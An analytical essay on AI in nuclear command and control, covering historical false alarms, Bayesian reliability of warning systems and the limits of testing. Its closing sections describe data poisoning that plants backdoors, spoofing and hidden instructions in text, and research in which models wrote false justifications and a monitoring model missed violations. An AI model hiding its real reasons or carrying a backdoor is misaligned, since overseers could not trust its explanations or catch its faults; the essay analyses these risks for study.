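Theory alone cannot settle whether caution or alarm would prevail, although an experiment described later tested people's responses to automated nuclear threats. There is at least one real case of a misreading. In 2015 Russian television showed a plan for Status-6, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that would have to steer itself across an ocean. Geist and Lohn think Russia probably meant it as a last resort for retaliation if American defences could stop its missiles, but Western observers saw it as a doomsday weapon.

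Secrecy makes such beliefs hard to correct. A government that wants to show how many missile silos it has can let other countries count them by satellite. Lin says that nobody can tell what a computer is doing without seeing its code, and that the owner can easily disguise the code's purpose. Publishing the real code might show an enemy how to fool the system. A simple denial is weak evidence, because a government with something to hide would issue the same one. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) see no simple way to verify promises of human control.

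Rivals can only study each other's wording. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, notes that China affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons in 2024, but that its 2025 arms control paper referred only to "relevant weapon systems". The change may mean nothing, but a suspicious planner in Washington would not assume so. Outsiders also disagree about who can order a Chinese launch. SIPRI's researchers think the order may have to come from a collective body, while according to AI Frontiers the chairman of the Central Military Commission can give it alone.

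Geist and Lohn mention a drastic remedy: giving the adversary a copy of the algorithm that advises on escalation. The adversary could then see what would provoke a response and would have less reason to imagine something worse. But it could also go right up to that limit or look for ways to trick the program. They reply that a government should never field such software unless it would remain safe in the adversary's hands, because the adversary may steal it anyway. That is sensible, but a government confident that its software met this standard would still have to persuade the adversary that the copy was genuine.

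### Falling behind, and being found

Fear of a rival's progress might also push governments to adopt AI before it is ready. AI Frontiers compares AI with earlier arms races, in which countries could tolerate being second. Germany launched 17 large warships between 1908 and 1912 while Britain launched 29, but the German fleet remained a threat. China deters the United States with about 600 warheads, although the United States has about 3,700. With AI, leaders may believe that a country that falls behind will never catch up. Participants in the study by Wehsener and colleagues described a "race to the bottom". Saltini and Pan add that states which feel weaker may accept riskier AI in return for faster decisions.

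The argument is stronger for conventional war than for nuclear command. A country that can retaliate after an attack does not need to make decisions faster than its enemy, just as China has not needed as many warheads as the United States. Only a country that fears losing its weapons within minutes has much reason to compete on speed. The evidence from 2026 is mixed, but it shows a race much more clearly outside nuclear command. Kimball writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to put AI into nuclear command as well as conventional systems. But Scharre and Depp (2026) say in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work on some, such as cybersecurity, continues. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned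 nuclear decisions. Published requests probably leave out the most secret projects, so this is only modest evidence of restraint.

AI used outside NC3 could also threaten nuclear stability. Submarines and mobile missile launchers survive because the enemy cannot find them. If AI and better sensors could find them, their owner might build more weapons or feel pressure to fire early in a crisis. Even then, a launcher could escape by driving away while a missile is in flight. Geist and Lohn estimate that a submarine-launched missile with a ten-minute flight would need three 475-kiloton warheads to be sure of destroying one launcher, while cruise missiles fired from nearby would need only one or two. They worry most about a capability that nearly works, because it could tempt one side to attack and frighten the other. SIPRI's researchers expect large and varied arsenals to survive in the near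 future, but they think smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. Those countries would then find it harder to adopt the policy of waiting that makes warning errors less dangerous.

### The case for optimism

Geist and Lohn gave more space than most later writers to the case that AI could reduce the risk of nuclear war. A government that wants to guarantee retaliation is tempted to launch while under attack, so a false alarm could lead it to start a nuclear war. More reliable warning would ease the conflict between guaranteeing retaliation and avoiding a mistaken launch. Better intelligence would also make it harder to prepare an attack in secret, so allies would need less reassurance, the United States could keep fewer weapons, and its rivals would have less to fear.

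They attached demanding conditions. Both sides would need peaceful intentions, justified trust in the system, and equally good intelligence, since the weaker side would otherwise feel exposed. A state that thought it could predict its rival's reactions might also take more risks. Workshop participants agreed that the most dangerous period comes just after AI introduces a new capability, before people have learned how it fails. They expected the risk to fall later, perhaps until the system made fewer errors than people do. A government would have to get through the dangerous period first, and a crisis could arise during it.

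Some Chinese scholars have made similar arguments. Saalman describes a 2018 Tsinghua University report that argued better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when rivals distrust each other and have to guess at intentions. An academic at Dalian Maritime University wrote in 2022 that more reliable warning could reduce misjudgements. Other Chinese experts fear arms races and weaker deterrence, so opinion in China is divided much as it is in the United States.

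AI can help prevent misreadings of facts, such as where a missile will land, but SIPRI's researchers doubt that it can do as well with intentions, which it has to infer from actions. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how crises escalate, but not to reduce the human role in launch decisions. Staff could compare the models' suggestions with other views in peacetime, but during a crisis the suggestions would be guesses about a frightened opponent that nobody could check in time.

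Communications offer the most convincing reason for optimism. Experts at a workshop held by Wehsener and colleagues thought AI could make nuclear communications harder to jam. A leader who trusts that an order will still reach the submarines after an attack has less reason to give it before one. The argument has few steps, and it doesn't depend on a program judging whether an attack is real or what an enemy wants. This use of AI also does well on CNAS's three factors, provided people still make the decision and older radios still work if the software fails. The main objection is that new digital equipment gives hackers new ways to break in, as Hays also warns. Commanders who came to doubt their links to the President might feel they had to use their weapons or lose them, which is the pressure better communications should relieve.

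## What past false alarms and automation failures show

Warning systems have produced many false alarms that can be compared with the theory. For a few of them, declassified documents show what appeared on the screens, what the people watching knew, and how long they took to find the mistake.

After two false alarms in June 1980, US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian headquarters that assesses missile warnings. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted the telephone conferences that duty officers held when something needed explaining. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences and another 147, roughly one every four days, about detections that might have been threats to North America. Four alarms led to a "threat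 assessment conference", which brings in senior figures such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. None led to a missile attack conference, which includes the President.

Sensors caused two of the four false alarms. In October 1979 a radar picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit and generated a false report of a missile launch. Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, took the call at four in the morning and wondered how to use the "remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). In March 1980 sensor data briefly made a Soviet training launch look like a threat to the United States.

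The other two alarms began inside NORAD's own computers. Such faults were rare. NORAD guessed that there were two or three a year, but nobody had kept records. On those rough figures, a computer fault was far more likely than a sensor detection to reach senior officers, possibly because officers had a lot of practice explaining odd sensor signals but very little with computer faults.

### November 1979: test data on the live screens

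On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed a mass Soviet attack. Ten fighters took off. The aircraft from which the President would direct a nuclear war also took off, but the President was not on board.

NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack when the simulation somehow crossed into the live display and caused a false alarm. Engineers could never reproduce the fault. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats the familiar story that a technician put a training tape into a NORAD computer by mistake, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this "wrong tape" account a distortion.

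The false data did not reach the lines that ran directly from the sensors to the command posts. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded an explanation from Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense. Brown wrote that officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed inconsistencies within a minute. The satellites were working normally and reporting no launches, and the radars detected nothing, though NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching. Brown wrote that the conference dismissed the warning in under six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight.

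Brown told President Carter that the events were reassuring overall, because people could override the computer's mistakes. He also said that a ban on connecting the test computer without warning had made a repeat impossible, but this assurance covered only one cause of false alarms. Four months later, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980) explained to Brown what had happened around simulation tests of a new radar.

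### June 1980: zeros that turned into twos

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. Each message was formatted like a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In 1980 a chip costing less than 50 cents began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russia's nuclear forces, reconstructed the night of 3 June on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), from documents that disagree in places.

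| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows two submarine-launched missiles, and 200 of them 18 seconds later |
| 2 | Strategic Air Command sends crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 3 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 6 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
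| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a conference; a display soon shows 220 missiles that have already landed |
| 15 | NORAD judges the information false |
| 24 | The duty officer upgrades the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 32 | The conference ends, and Strategic Air Command ends its alert a minute later |

Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, and for good reasons. The sensors reported nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. NORAD's staff could not use their own screen to trace the fault, because it received its data by another route and never showed the false missiles.

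The senators concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war and that the human part of the system had worked. Podvig is less impressed, because the alert lasted half an hour after people had good reason to disbelieve it. The senators wrote that the duty officer called the larger conference to close the matter and assure everyone that there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation far too generous, since NORAD had already judged the data false, and he thinks the officers were following checklists that had no entry for "I don't trust this thing". He asks readers to imagine that the screen had shown a sophisticated AI's assessment instead of a few odd numbers. A call to NORAD might not have settled anything if nobody there knew how the program had reached its answer.

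Engineers then installed an automatic check to catch the bad messages. On 6 June the fault came back despite the check. Bomber crews started their engines again, and Strategic Air Command stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the conference had ended. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that the failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation "very serious".

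The repairs that followed were simple. NORAD removed the missile counts from its line-checking messages and gave its staff a display of what they were sending out. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds before alerting crews. To prevent a repeat of 1979, the Air Force spent $16 million moving software testing to a separate site, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors. But in 1985 the GAO reported that the false events "have not stopped".

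### September 1983: five missiles from Montana

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer in a bunker south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. It gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty commander, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out the probable cause. The Soviet satellite watched the American missile fields at a very shallow angle, which its designers had chosen so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. But at that moment the satellite, a missile base in Montana and the sun were in a straight line. High clouds over the base could have reflected sunlight into the infrared sensors, where it would have looked like the hot gas from a rocket engine.

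Petrov knew none of this, but he had other reasons for doubt, which Chatham House collected from his interviews. He expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles and more than one base. No radar or telescope had confirmed the launches. As an engineer who had spent weeks debugging the main computer, he was suspicious of the top reliability rating because the system should not have been able to give it in those conditions. However, readings from other satellites in the network matched the warning. Petrov later put the odds at 50/50, but he reported a false alarm.

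Writing on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), Podvig praises Petrov's decision but doubts that it saved the world. The computer sent such alarms up the chain automatically, and Petrov had at least three levels of command above him. Even if all of them had believed the warning, Podvig argues, the General Staff would at most have issued a preliminary command to ready the forces. Soviet plans called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. Chatham House's researchers think the alarm could very easily have led to nuclear retaliation, but they write that the Soviet Union probably did not plan to launch on warning, which supports Podvig. However, he assumes that frightened leaders would have followed the plan.

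### January 1995: a rocket to study the northern lights

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from the Norwegian coast. This time the sensors had detected a real object, but a computer classified it as a combat missile. Its path resembled that of an American Trident missile fired from a submarine, and Russian officers had worried that a single nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could blind their radars before a larger attack.

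Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice did not reach the radar crew. According to one Russian account, the notice gave the place but not the time, which depended on the weather. The officers dismissed the threat within minutes, once they saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia, toward the Arctic island of Spitsbergen.

*The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (Russia Matters, 2020) compares Western and Russian accounts, which differ widely on how dangerous the incident was. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. President Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Podvig thinks it highly unlikely that the alarm reached Yeltsin, finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day, and rates the danger at three out of ten. James Woolsey,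 a former CIA director, told Congress in 1996 that the incident had caused "some sort of alert, not a full strategic alert", according to the Nuclear Museum. Yeltsin's statement is weak evidence of danger because his government had a motive to exaggerate. The war in Chechnya had made the Russian army look feeble, and a Moscow newspaper suggested within days that he wanted to remind the West of his arsenal.

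### Too much automation, and too little

In 2003 the Patriot, an American air-defence system that can detect, identify and fire at targets largely automatically, shot down two friendly aircraft. Scharre said in the CSIS debate that the operators were nominally in control but did not understand the complex system they were running, which had encountered conditions it could not handle. His brief account leaves out what information the crews had besides the Patriot's identification of the target. That is the most important missing detail, because NORAD's officers could overrule their screens only by looking at the satellites and radars directly. Without another source of information, a Patriot crew could hardly check the system's identification before approving or rejecting it.

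In 2007, six nuclear-armed cruise missiles were flown across the country without anyone noticing. The accident is better evidence for automation than for the case against AI, where Scharre also used it. A program could have compared the list of missiles on the aircraft with the list of warheads in storage and blocked the flight if they didn't match. It wouldn't need machine learning, and anyone could see why it had blocked the flight. A similar check might have stopped the US military from mistakenly sending nose-cone assemblies for nuclear missiles to Taiwan the year before.

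### Perimeter

Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them and cut their links to the missiles before they could order retaliation. In response, they developed a partly automatic system called Perimeter, which took shape in the 1980s. According to the National Security Archive, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch special rockets only after certain conditions were met, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the political and military leadership. The rockets would then transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

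So people remained at one point in the chain, but they would have been in a poor position to question anything, with no leaders to consult and very little time. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, was uneasy that so few people held the launch orders and so much of the rest was automatic.

Perimeter required actual explosions before a launch, a safeguard that the American dead-hand proposal of 2019 lacked. A false alarm caused by sunlight on a cloud could not have met that condition. Leaders who trusted the system also had less reason to launch on an unconfirmed warning.

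Perimeter's present state is uncertain. The National Security Archive wrote in 2012 that the system may have been operational as late as the early 1990s, and that only declassified Russian records could show what became of it. Confident claims that Russia has a working doomsday machine, or that it has scrapped one, go beyond that evidence.

### Would a modern AI have helped?

Lin argues that an AI that combined all the early-warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the 1979 alarm for a real attack. A realistic training tape contains everything the sensors would report in a real attack. Only somebody who could look beyond the sensor data would realise that the alarm was false.

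Brown's memo undercuts Lin's argument as an account of 1979, because the test data appeared on the display while the direct lines from the satellites and radars showed no attack. A program reading those lines would have had the same evidence of a false alarm as the officers and might have detected it sooner, but one reading only NORAD's processed output would have treated the attack as real. Lin's warning applies better to a future system that combines every sensor. Staff rehearsing with that system would have to simulate every sensor, and if the simulated data entered the live system, none of its inputs would contradict the others. To guard against this, the designers would need to keep at least one sensor feed out of the program and have a person monitor it.

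A common reply to Lin is that software can look for anomalies as well as attacks. Mineiro made a similar point in the CSIS debate when she said that recognising deviations from a pattern is among the things machines do best. Engineers could train a program on test launches and space launches, in which satellites detect the engines first and radars detect the rocket minutes later. The program would then flag any reports that broke that sequence. In June 1980 it would have flagged many anomalies, including 220 missiles reported to have landed without any sensor tracking them.

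A hand-written rule could have caught that too, and the failure of the automatic check on 6 June shows that a checker can itself be faulty. There is also a danger of missing a real attack. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the staff could have recognised one if stray and erroneous data had come first. An enemy might send such data on purpose, and a program that hid anomalies would then help the attacker. It would be safer for the software to mark strange data as doubtful and leave it on the screen.

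Whether a classifier would have recognised Petrov's alarm as false depends on when engineers trained it. The satellite network was new in 1983, so a classifier trained on its early data would probably have seen few or no examples of that alignment of sun, cloud and satellite. By 2000, Forden and colleagues wrote, the Russians had more than 15 years of experience and an "enviable database" of natural phenomena. A modern classifier trained on that database might well recognise the reflection, but only because the system had operated for years and produced false alarms to learn from. From 1984 the Soviet Union also seems to have reduced the need to recognise reflections by keeping another satellite watching the same missile fields from a very different angle, so that sunlight could not cause a false detection on both at once.

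Petrov's reasoning would be hard to turn into a rule. Chatham House suggests that programmers could include factors such as the number of missiles, but doubts that they could foresee every situation. A rule that five missiles are too few for a first strike would have given the right answer in 1983. But in 1995 the Russian officers feared an attack by a single missile, and software using that rule would have classified such an attack as a false alarm.

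AI might have been more useful in 1995 for clerical work. Software could have matched the Norwegian notice to the radar track, much as O'Brien hoped AI would connect the photographs of the *Aleksandrovsk*. But someone would first have had to give it the notice, and the radar crew could have used the notice without AI. A better program for recognising aircraft might have reduced the Patriots' mistakes, but it would also have given the crews more reason to trust it, making the remaining mistakes harder to catch.

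### Why the record is hard to read

There are too few cases to estimate the odds of nuclear war. Even if each of the four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980 had carried a 50 percent chance of nuclear war, which is absurdly high, all four would still have ended peacefully one time in 16. The useful evidence is therefore in the details of the cases, such as who had a direct line to a radar.

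Historians can also study only the alarms that people caught, since a failure that led to nuclear war might have left nobody to investigate it. A subtler bias favours people over machines, because an officer overruling a computer is more likely to be reported than software correctly discarding a reflection as a false signal.

Secrecy keeps more cases out of the public record. The outside world did not learn about Petrov until the 1990s. On 28 May 1980, one command post's screen showed 9,000 missiles for a few seconds, and the public did not learn of this false alarm until the National Security Archive published Brown's memo in 2012. The Soviet Union apparently had its own "training tape" accident in the 1970s, which Podvig knows of only from a brief mention.

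Accounts of false alarms that become public tend to grow more dramatic with retelling. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote that in November 1979 Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to report 250 Soviet missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the President when Odom rang again to say it was a false alarm. Something like this probably happened, but according to the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 missiles that night. The figure of 2,200 looks more like the stray twos of the June 1980 false alarm, so someone may have confused the two nights.

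Official accounts are also biased, towards reassurance. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, argues that defence officials blamed cheap chips and individual mistakes to avoid admitting that the organisation had failed. He adds that the same alarms could have gone worse during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that staff doubted the 1979 warning from the start partly because relations with Moscow were fairly calm. Of the four best-known alarms, only the 1983 alarm came at a time of extreme tension, and Petrov was on duty that night because a colleague was ill.

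## Whether AI could be shown to be reliable enough

The past alarms are too few, and the machines involved too old, for anyone to estimate from them how often a warning system that uses AI would fail. Engineers facing such a question usually choose an acceptable error rate, then ask whether any test could show that a system meets it. Hays describes the standard for nuclear weapons as one that leaves no margin for error. No test can show that a machine or a person will never make an error, so in practice the standard has to be a very low error rate.

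### What an alarm is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, or about one attack in 270 years. Suppose also that a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. (The American system produced four serious false alarms in 18 months of 1979 and 1980.) The alarm sounds, and the President asks how likely it is that missiles are coming.

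The tempting answer is 99 per cent. But that is the chance of an alarm if there is an attack, and the President wants the chance of an attack if there is an alarm. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the second figure:

chance that an alarm is real = (a × d) ÷ [(a × d) + (1 − a) × f]

Here *a* is the chance of an attack that day, *d* the share of attacks the sensor detects and *f* its false-alarm rate.

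- Attack and alarm: 0.00001 × 0.99 = 0.0000099
- Alarm without an attack: 0.99999 × 0.0001 = 0.0001, after rounding
- Chance that the alarm is real: 0.0000099 ÷ (0.0000099 + 0.0001) = 0.09, or 9 per cent

Ten alarms in eleven are false. The sensor is a good one, but attacks are rarer than its mistakes.

The answer depends heavily on *a*, the chance of an attack on a given day, which nobody knows. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* defines such a probability as a degree of belief and warns that the figures may be fuzzy because so little evidence supports them. If officials in a crisis put the chance of an attack that day at 1 in 1,000, the same alarm would have about a 91 per cent chance of being real, although false alarms would be no rarer than before.

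A machine-learning program also contains an assumption about *a*, which the officers using the program may not know. If developers train a classifier on equal numbers of attack days and ordinary days, and nobody corrects for this afterwards, the program works as if every day carried a 50 per cent chance of attack. Its screen would then show a 99.99 per cent probability that the alarm above was real.

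Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to reliability. If an attack came on one day in 100,000, a program that never reported one would be right on the other 99,999. In *Prove It Before You Use It*, Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) worry that a long run of correct "no attack" reports will convince officers that a system is more accurate than it is.

### Two sensors, one program

Dual phenomenology is the usual remedy for a sensor that is wrong more often than attacks occur. The Nautilus Institute describes a US Strategic Command instruction that uses it to assess the threat when satellites detect a possible missile event. The table shows how much it helps over ten million days, a period in which the figures above imply 100 attacks.

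| Arrangement | Attacks reported | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Two independent sensors that must agree | 98 | 0.1 | 99.9% |
| Two sensors read by one AI layer, which makes both err on 1 day in 100,000 | 98 | 100 | about 50% |

Two independent sensors of the same quality both detect an attack 0.99 × 0.99 = 98 per cent of the time. The chance that both raise a false alarm on the same day is 0.0001 × 0.0001, or 1 in 100 million. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an attack is real when both sensors report one is 0.0000098 ÷ (0.0000098 + 0.00000001) = 0.999. However, requiring both sensors to agree means missing about two attacks in a hundred, compared with one for a single sensor.

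Now suppose that one AI program processes both feeds, and that on 1 day in 100,000 a fault in it makes both sensors appear to report an attack. The probability that an attack is real when both sensors appear to report one is then 0.0000098 ÷ (0.0000098 + 0.00001) = 0.495, or about one in two.

That shared fault accounts for only a tenth of each sensor's false alarms. An engineer who tested the sensors one at a time would find nothing wrong, since each would still detect 99 per cent of attacks and give a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. To bring the pair back to 99 per cent, the designers would have to limit shared faults to about 1 day in ten million.

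The value of dual phenomenology comes from the independence of the two reports, which having two sensors does not guarantee. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, does not assume independence without evidence. Without such evidence, the chance that both sensors err together could be anywhere from zero to the error rate of the better one. At the upper end of that range, the second sensor adds nothing, and the chance that an alarm is real is back at 9 per cent. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) adds that two sources can share biases and unrecognised assumptions even when analysts treat them as separate.

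There is still a case for combining the feeds. Richter and Tom (2026) explain in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* that fusion can reduce the effect of noise in any one sensor and keep the system working if a sensor fails. They found that Chinese military researchers are pursuing it to recognise missiles faster. But they worry that a fused assessment makes it harder to trace a detection back to one kind of sensor, and that officers short of time will trust one high-confidence assessment over the agreement of two separate ones. They conclude that China probably lacks a dual phenomenology rule, though they admit that outsiders can't be sure.

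Using a separate algorithm for each kind of sensor would help, and is one sign that would change their minds. But two programs trained on the same simulated attacks could still make the same mistakes.

### Eighty-two years of quiet days

Suppose a contractor says that a new program raises false alarms on fewer than 1 day in 10,000. The simplest test is to run it and wait. If the true rate is *p* per day, the chance of *n* days without a false alarm is (1 − p) multiplied by itself *n* times. To reach the usual 95 per cent confidence, the tester needs enough clean days that a program with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would have had only a 5 per cent chance of producing them:

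0.9999ⁿ = 0.05, so n = 29,956 days, or about 82 years

The number of error-free trials needed is roughly three divided by the target error rate. *R-BED* applies the same calculation to easier targets, requiring 299 error-free trials to show a rate below 1 in 100 and 2,995 for 1 in 1,000. A single false alarm during the test would lengthen the test to about 130 years. Showing that two sensors share a fault on fewer than 1 day in ten million would take 82,000 years.

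Passing a reliability test would show less than it seems to. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that "95 per cent confidence" means a system that was not reliable enough would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing, not that there is a 95 per cent chance that this system is reliable enough. The test also assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same, so a major software update may make much of the earlier record irrelevant.

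Engineers could shorten the 82-year test in several ways. They could run old sensor recordings through the new program. If it raised no false alarms on twenty years of recordings, that would support a claim that it raises them on no more than about 1 day in 2,400, provided the old sensors resembled the new ones. Running the program on ten satellites at once would collect data ten times faster, but if all ten were observing the same clouds under the same sun, the extra days of data would not be independent.

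Zhao and colleagues, writing about self-driving cars, suggest combining the test with what engineers already know about the design. A car can have a simple watchdog that brings it to a safe stop, and engineers can check the watchdog by conventional methods even if they cannot check the neural network that drives the car. Missile warning has no equivalent of a safe stop, because suppressing a doubtful alarm is safe only if there is no attack.

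A better shortcut is to make the tests harder. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares an unsafe model that misbehaves once in 1,000 prompts with a safer one that does so half as often. If a model handles 520 prompts without misbehaving, the odds that it is the unsafe one fall only to 0.77 times what they were. But if an unsafe model would fail a test 90 per cent of the time and a safe one 10 per cent, a single pass cuts those odds to a ninth, as much as about 4,400 clean routine prompts would. For a warning program, such tests might include sunlight on high cloud or a rehearsal tape on the live feed. Harder tests are the strongest answer to the 82 years, but they cover only the faults that somebody has thought to test for.

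*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Rachel Li, Chris Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding when to stop testing for faults nobody has thought of. It resembles a naturalist's estimate of the chance that the next animal will belong to a new species. The developer keeps testing until new kinds of failure become rare enough, and then has a mathematical limit on the chance that the next run will reveal another. The guarantee requires test cases drawn from the conditions in which people will use the system, or a known difference between the two. Developers of a coding assistant can draw on records of real sessions, but nobody has a comparable set of typical nuclear crises.

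Officials would also have to read a contractor's results carefully. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that, without the number of trials or a rounding rule, a reported failure rate of 0 per cent does not even establish that there were no failures. Thirty days without a false alarm would rule out only false-alarm rates above about 1 day in 10.

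### What simulation adds

A simulator can run 30,000 days in an afternoon. It can also generate attacks, which no archive contains, and vary their number, path and timing. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) describes simulation as a cheaper way to produce large amounts of varied training data. Simulation can supply enough days for a test, but relying on them assumes that they resemble real ones.

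Suppose that on 1 real day in 5,000, sunlight, cloud and satellite line up so that the program mistakes the sunlight for missiles, and that the simulator never reproduces this alignment. The program could pass 30,000 simulated days without an error, and running a million more would not reveal the fault. In service it would raise a false alarm about once every 14 years, twice the rate that the 30,000-day test appeared to rule out.

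The simulated attacks are even harder to check. *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025) reports on interviews with people who build synthetic data sets. They said that checking the data was subjective and relied on intuition, and that it was especially hard to define good data when no real data existed. Some said their companies prioritized producing more data over checking it.

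In nuclear warning, the simulations would depend on intelligence about other countries' missiles. Falcone and colleagues give the example of a program trained too narrowly on Russian and Chinese missiles that misclassifies a new North Korean one. Shanahan objects more broadly that no current simulation captures the whole of nuclear command during a real crisis.

Four years earlier, Falcone, a US Navy officer, had been more hopeful. In *Machine Learning Systems in Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Architecture*, Falcone (2019) proposed using deep learning to identify false sensor data before it caused a crisis, and compared this with software that finds cancers in medical scans. The comparison holds only partly, because warning centres have plenty of recordings of harmless events for a program to learn from but none of a real nuclear attack, whereas radiologists have scans both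 with and without cancer.

### Ninety-three components

Nuclear command depends on many parts, and small error rates add up. Reiner and Wehsener estimate that 93 American systems might use deep learning. If each is right 99.9 per cent of the time and they fail independently, the chance that all 93 are right at once is about 91 per cent (0.999^93). With the 39 systems they could identify, it is about 96 per cent. For all 93 to be right at once 99.9 per cent of the time, each could be wrong only about once in 93,000 times.

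Independence matters much less here than it did for the two sensors. Even if no two errors ever coincided, the chance of at least one would be 93 × 0.1 = 9.3 per cent, hardly more than before. The calculation is weak because it treats all errors alike. It overstates the risk for parts that back each other up, since a garbled message does little harm if the same order arrives by two other routes, and understates it for parts that feed each other. Shanahan warns that a minor error in one model could spread through connected systems and have effects out of all proportion to its size. To get a useful figure, an engineer would have to trace which programs' outputs become inputs to others.

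### When somebody wants it to fail

The calculations so far treat errors as bad luck. An adversary can cause them deliberately and choose the day.

One method is data poisoning, which means corrupting the examples a program learns from. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that poisoned data or tampered code can plant a backdoor, a hidden fault that appears only when a particular signal arrives. Ordinary testing is nearly useless against a backdoor because the program could run for 82 years without an error and still fail on the first day an enemy sent the signal.

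An attacker can also leave the program unaltered and feed it false inputs, which engineers call spoofing. Falcone and colleagues expect a major nuclear power to prefer hiding real missiles, to shorten the time its target has to respond. A terrorist group or a weaker state might instead invent false ones, hoping to start a war between others. Older systems can be spoofed and officers can be lied to, but AI can also be attacked through its training data and, for language models, through instructions hidden in the text they read. If one program reads both satellite and radar data, an attacker may need to fool only that program.

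### Reasons on a screen

Officers could more easily catch a program's mistakes if they could see why it had reached its answer. In CSIS's debate, Scharre pointed out that an airliner's rule-based software can also behave in ways nobody predicted, but that investigators can work out afterwards what went wrong, which they often cannot do with a large neural network. Lin adds in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that machine learning finds correlations, so on its own it can explain a conclusion only statistically, not causally.

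Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but this may not solve the problem, because the text may not show what decided the answer. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, reviews the research. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic gave two models hints about test questions. In cases where the hint changed the answer, one model mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and the other 39 per cent. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often wrote false justifications.

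Later work complicates this result by showing that an incomplete explanation is not always misleading. In July 2026, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava found that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures.

The 2026 evidence is mixed on whether reading a model's written reasoning helps someone catch a bad decision. In a British government test that Exame describes, one OpenAI model checked the records of another for violations. It missed 19 per cent of them when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full written reasoning. The number of records is not public, and nobody has explained why the checker did worse with the reasoning. One possibility is that related models miss the same problems, which would be another form of the shared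 sensor fault. Other researchers found cases in which the reasoning revealed problems that could not be seen from the actions alone.

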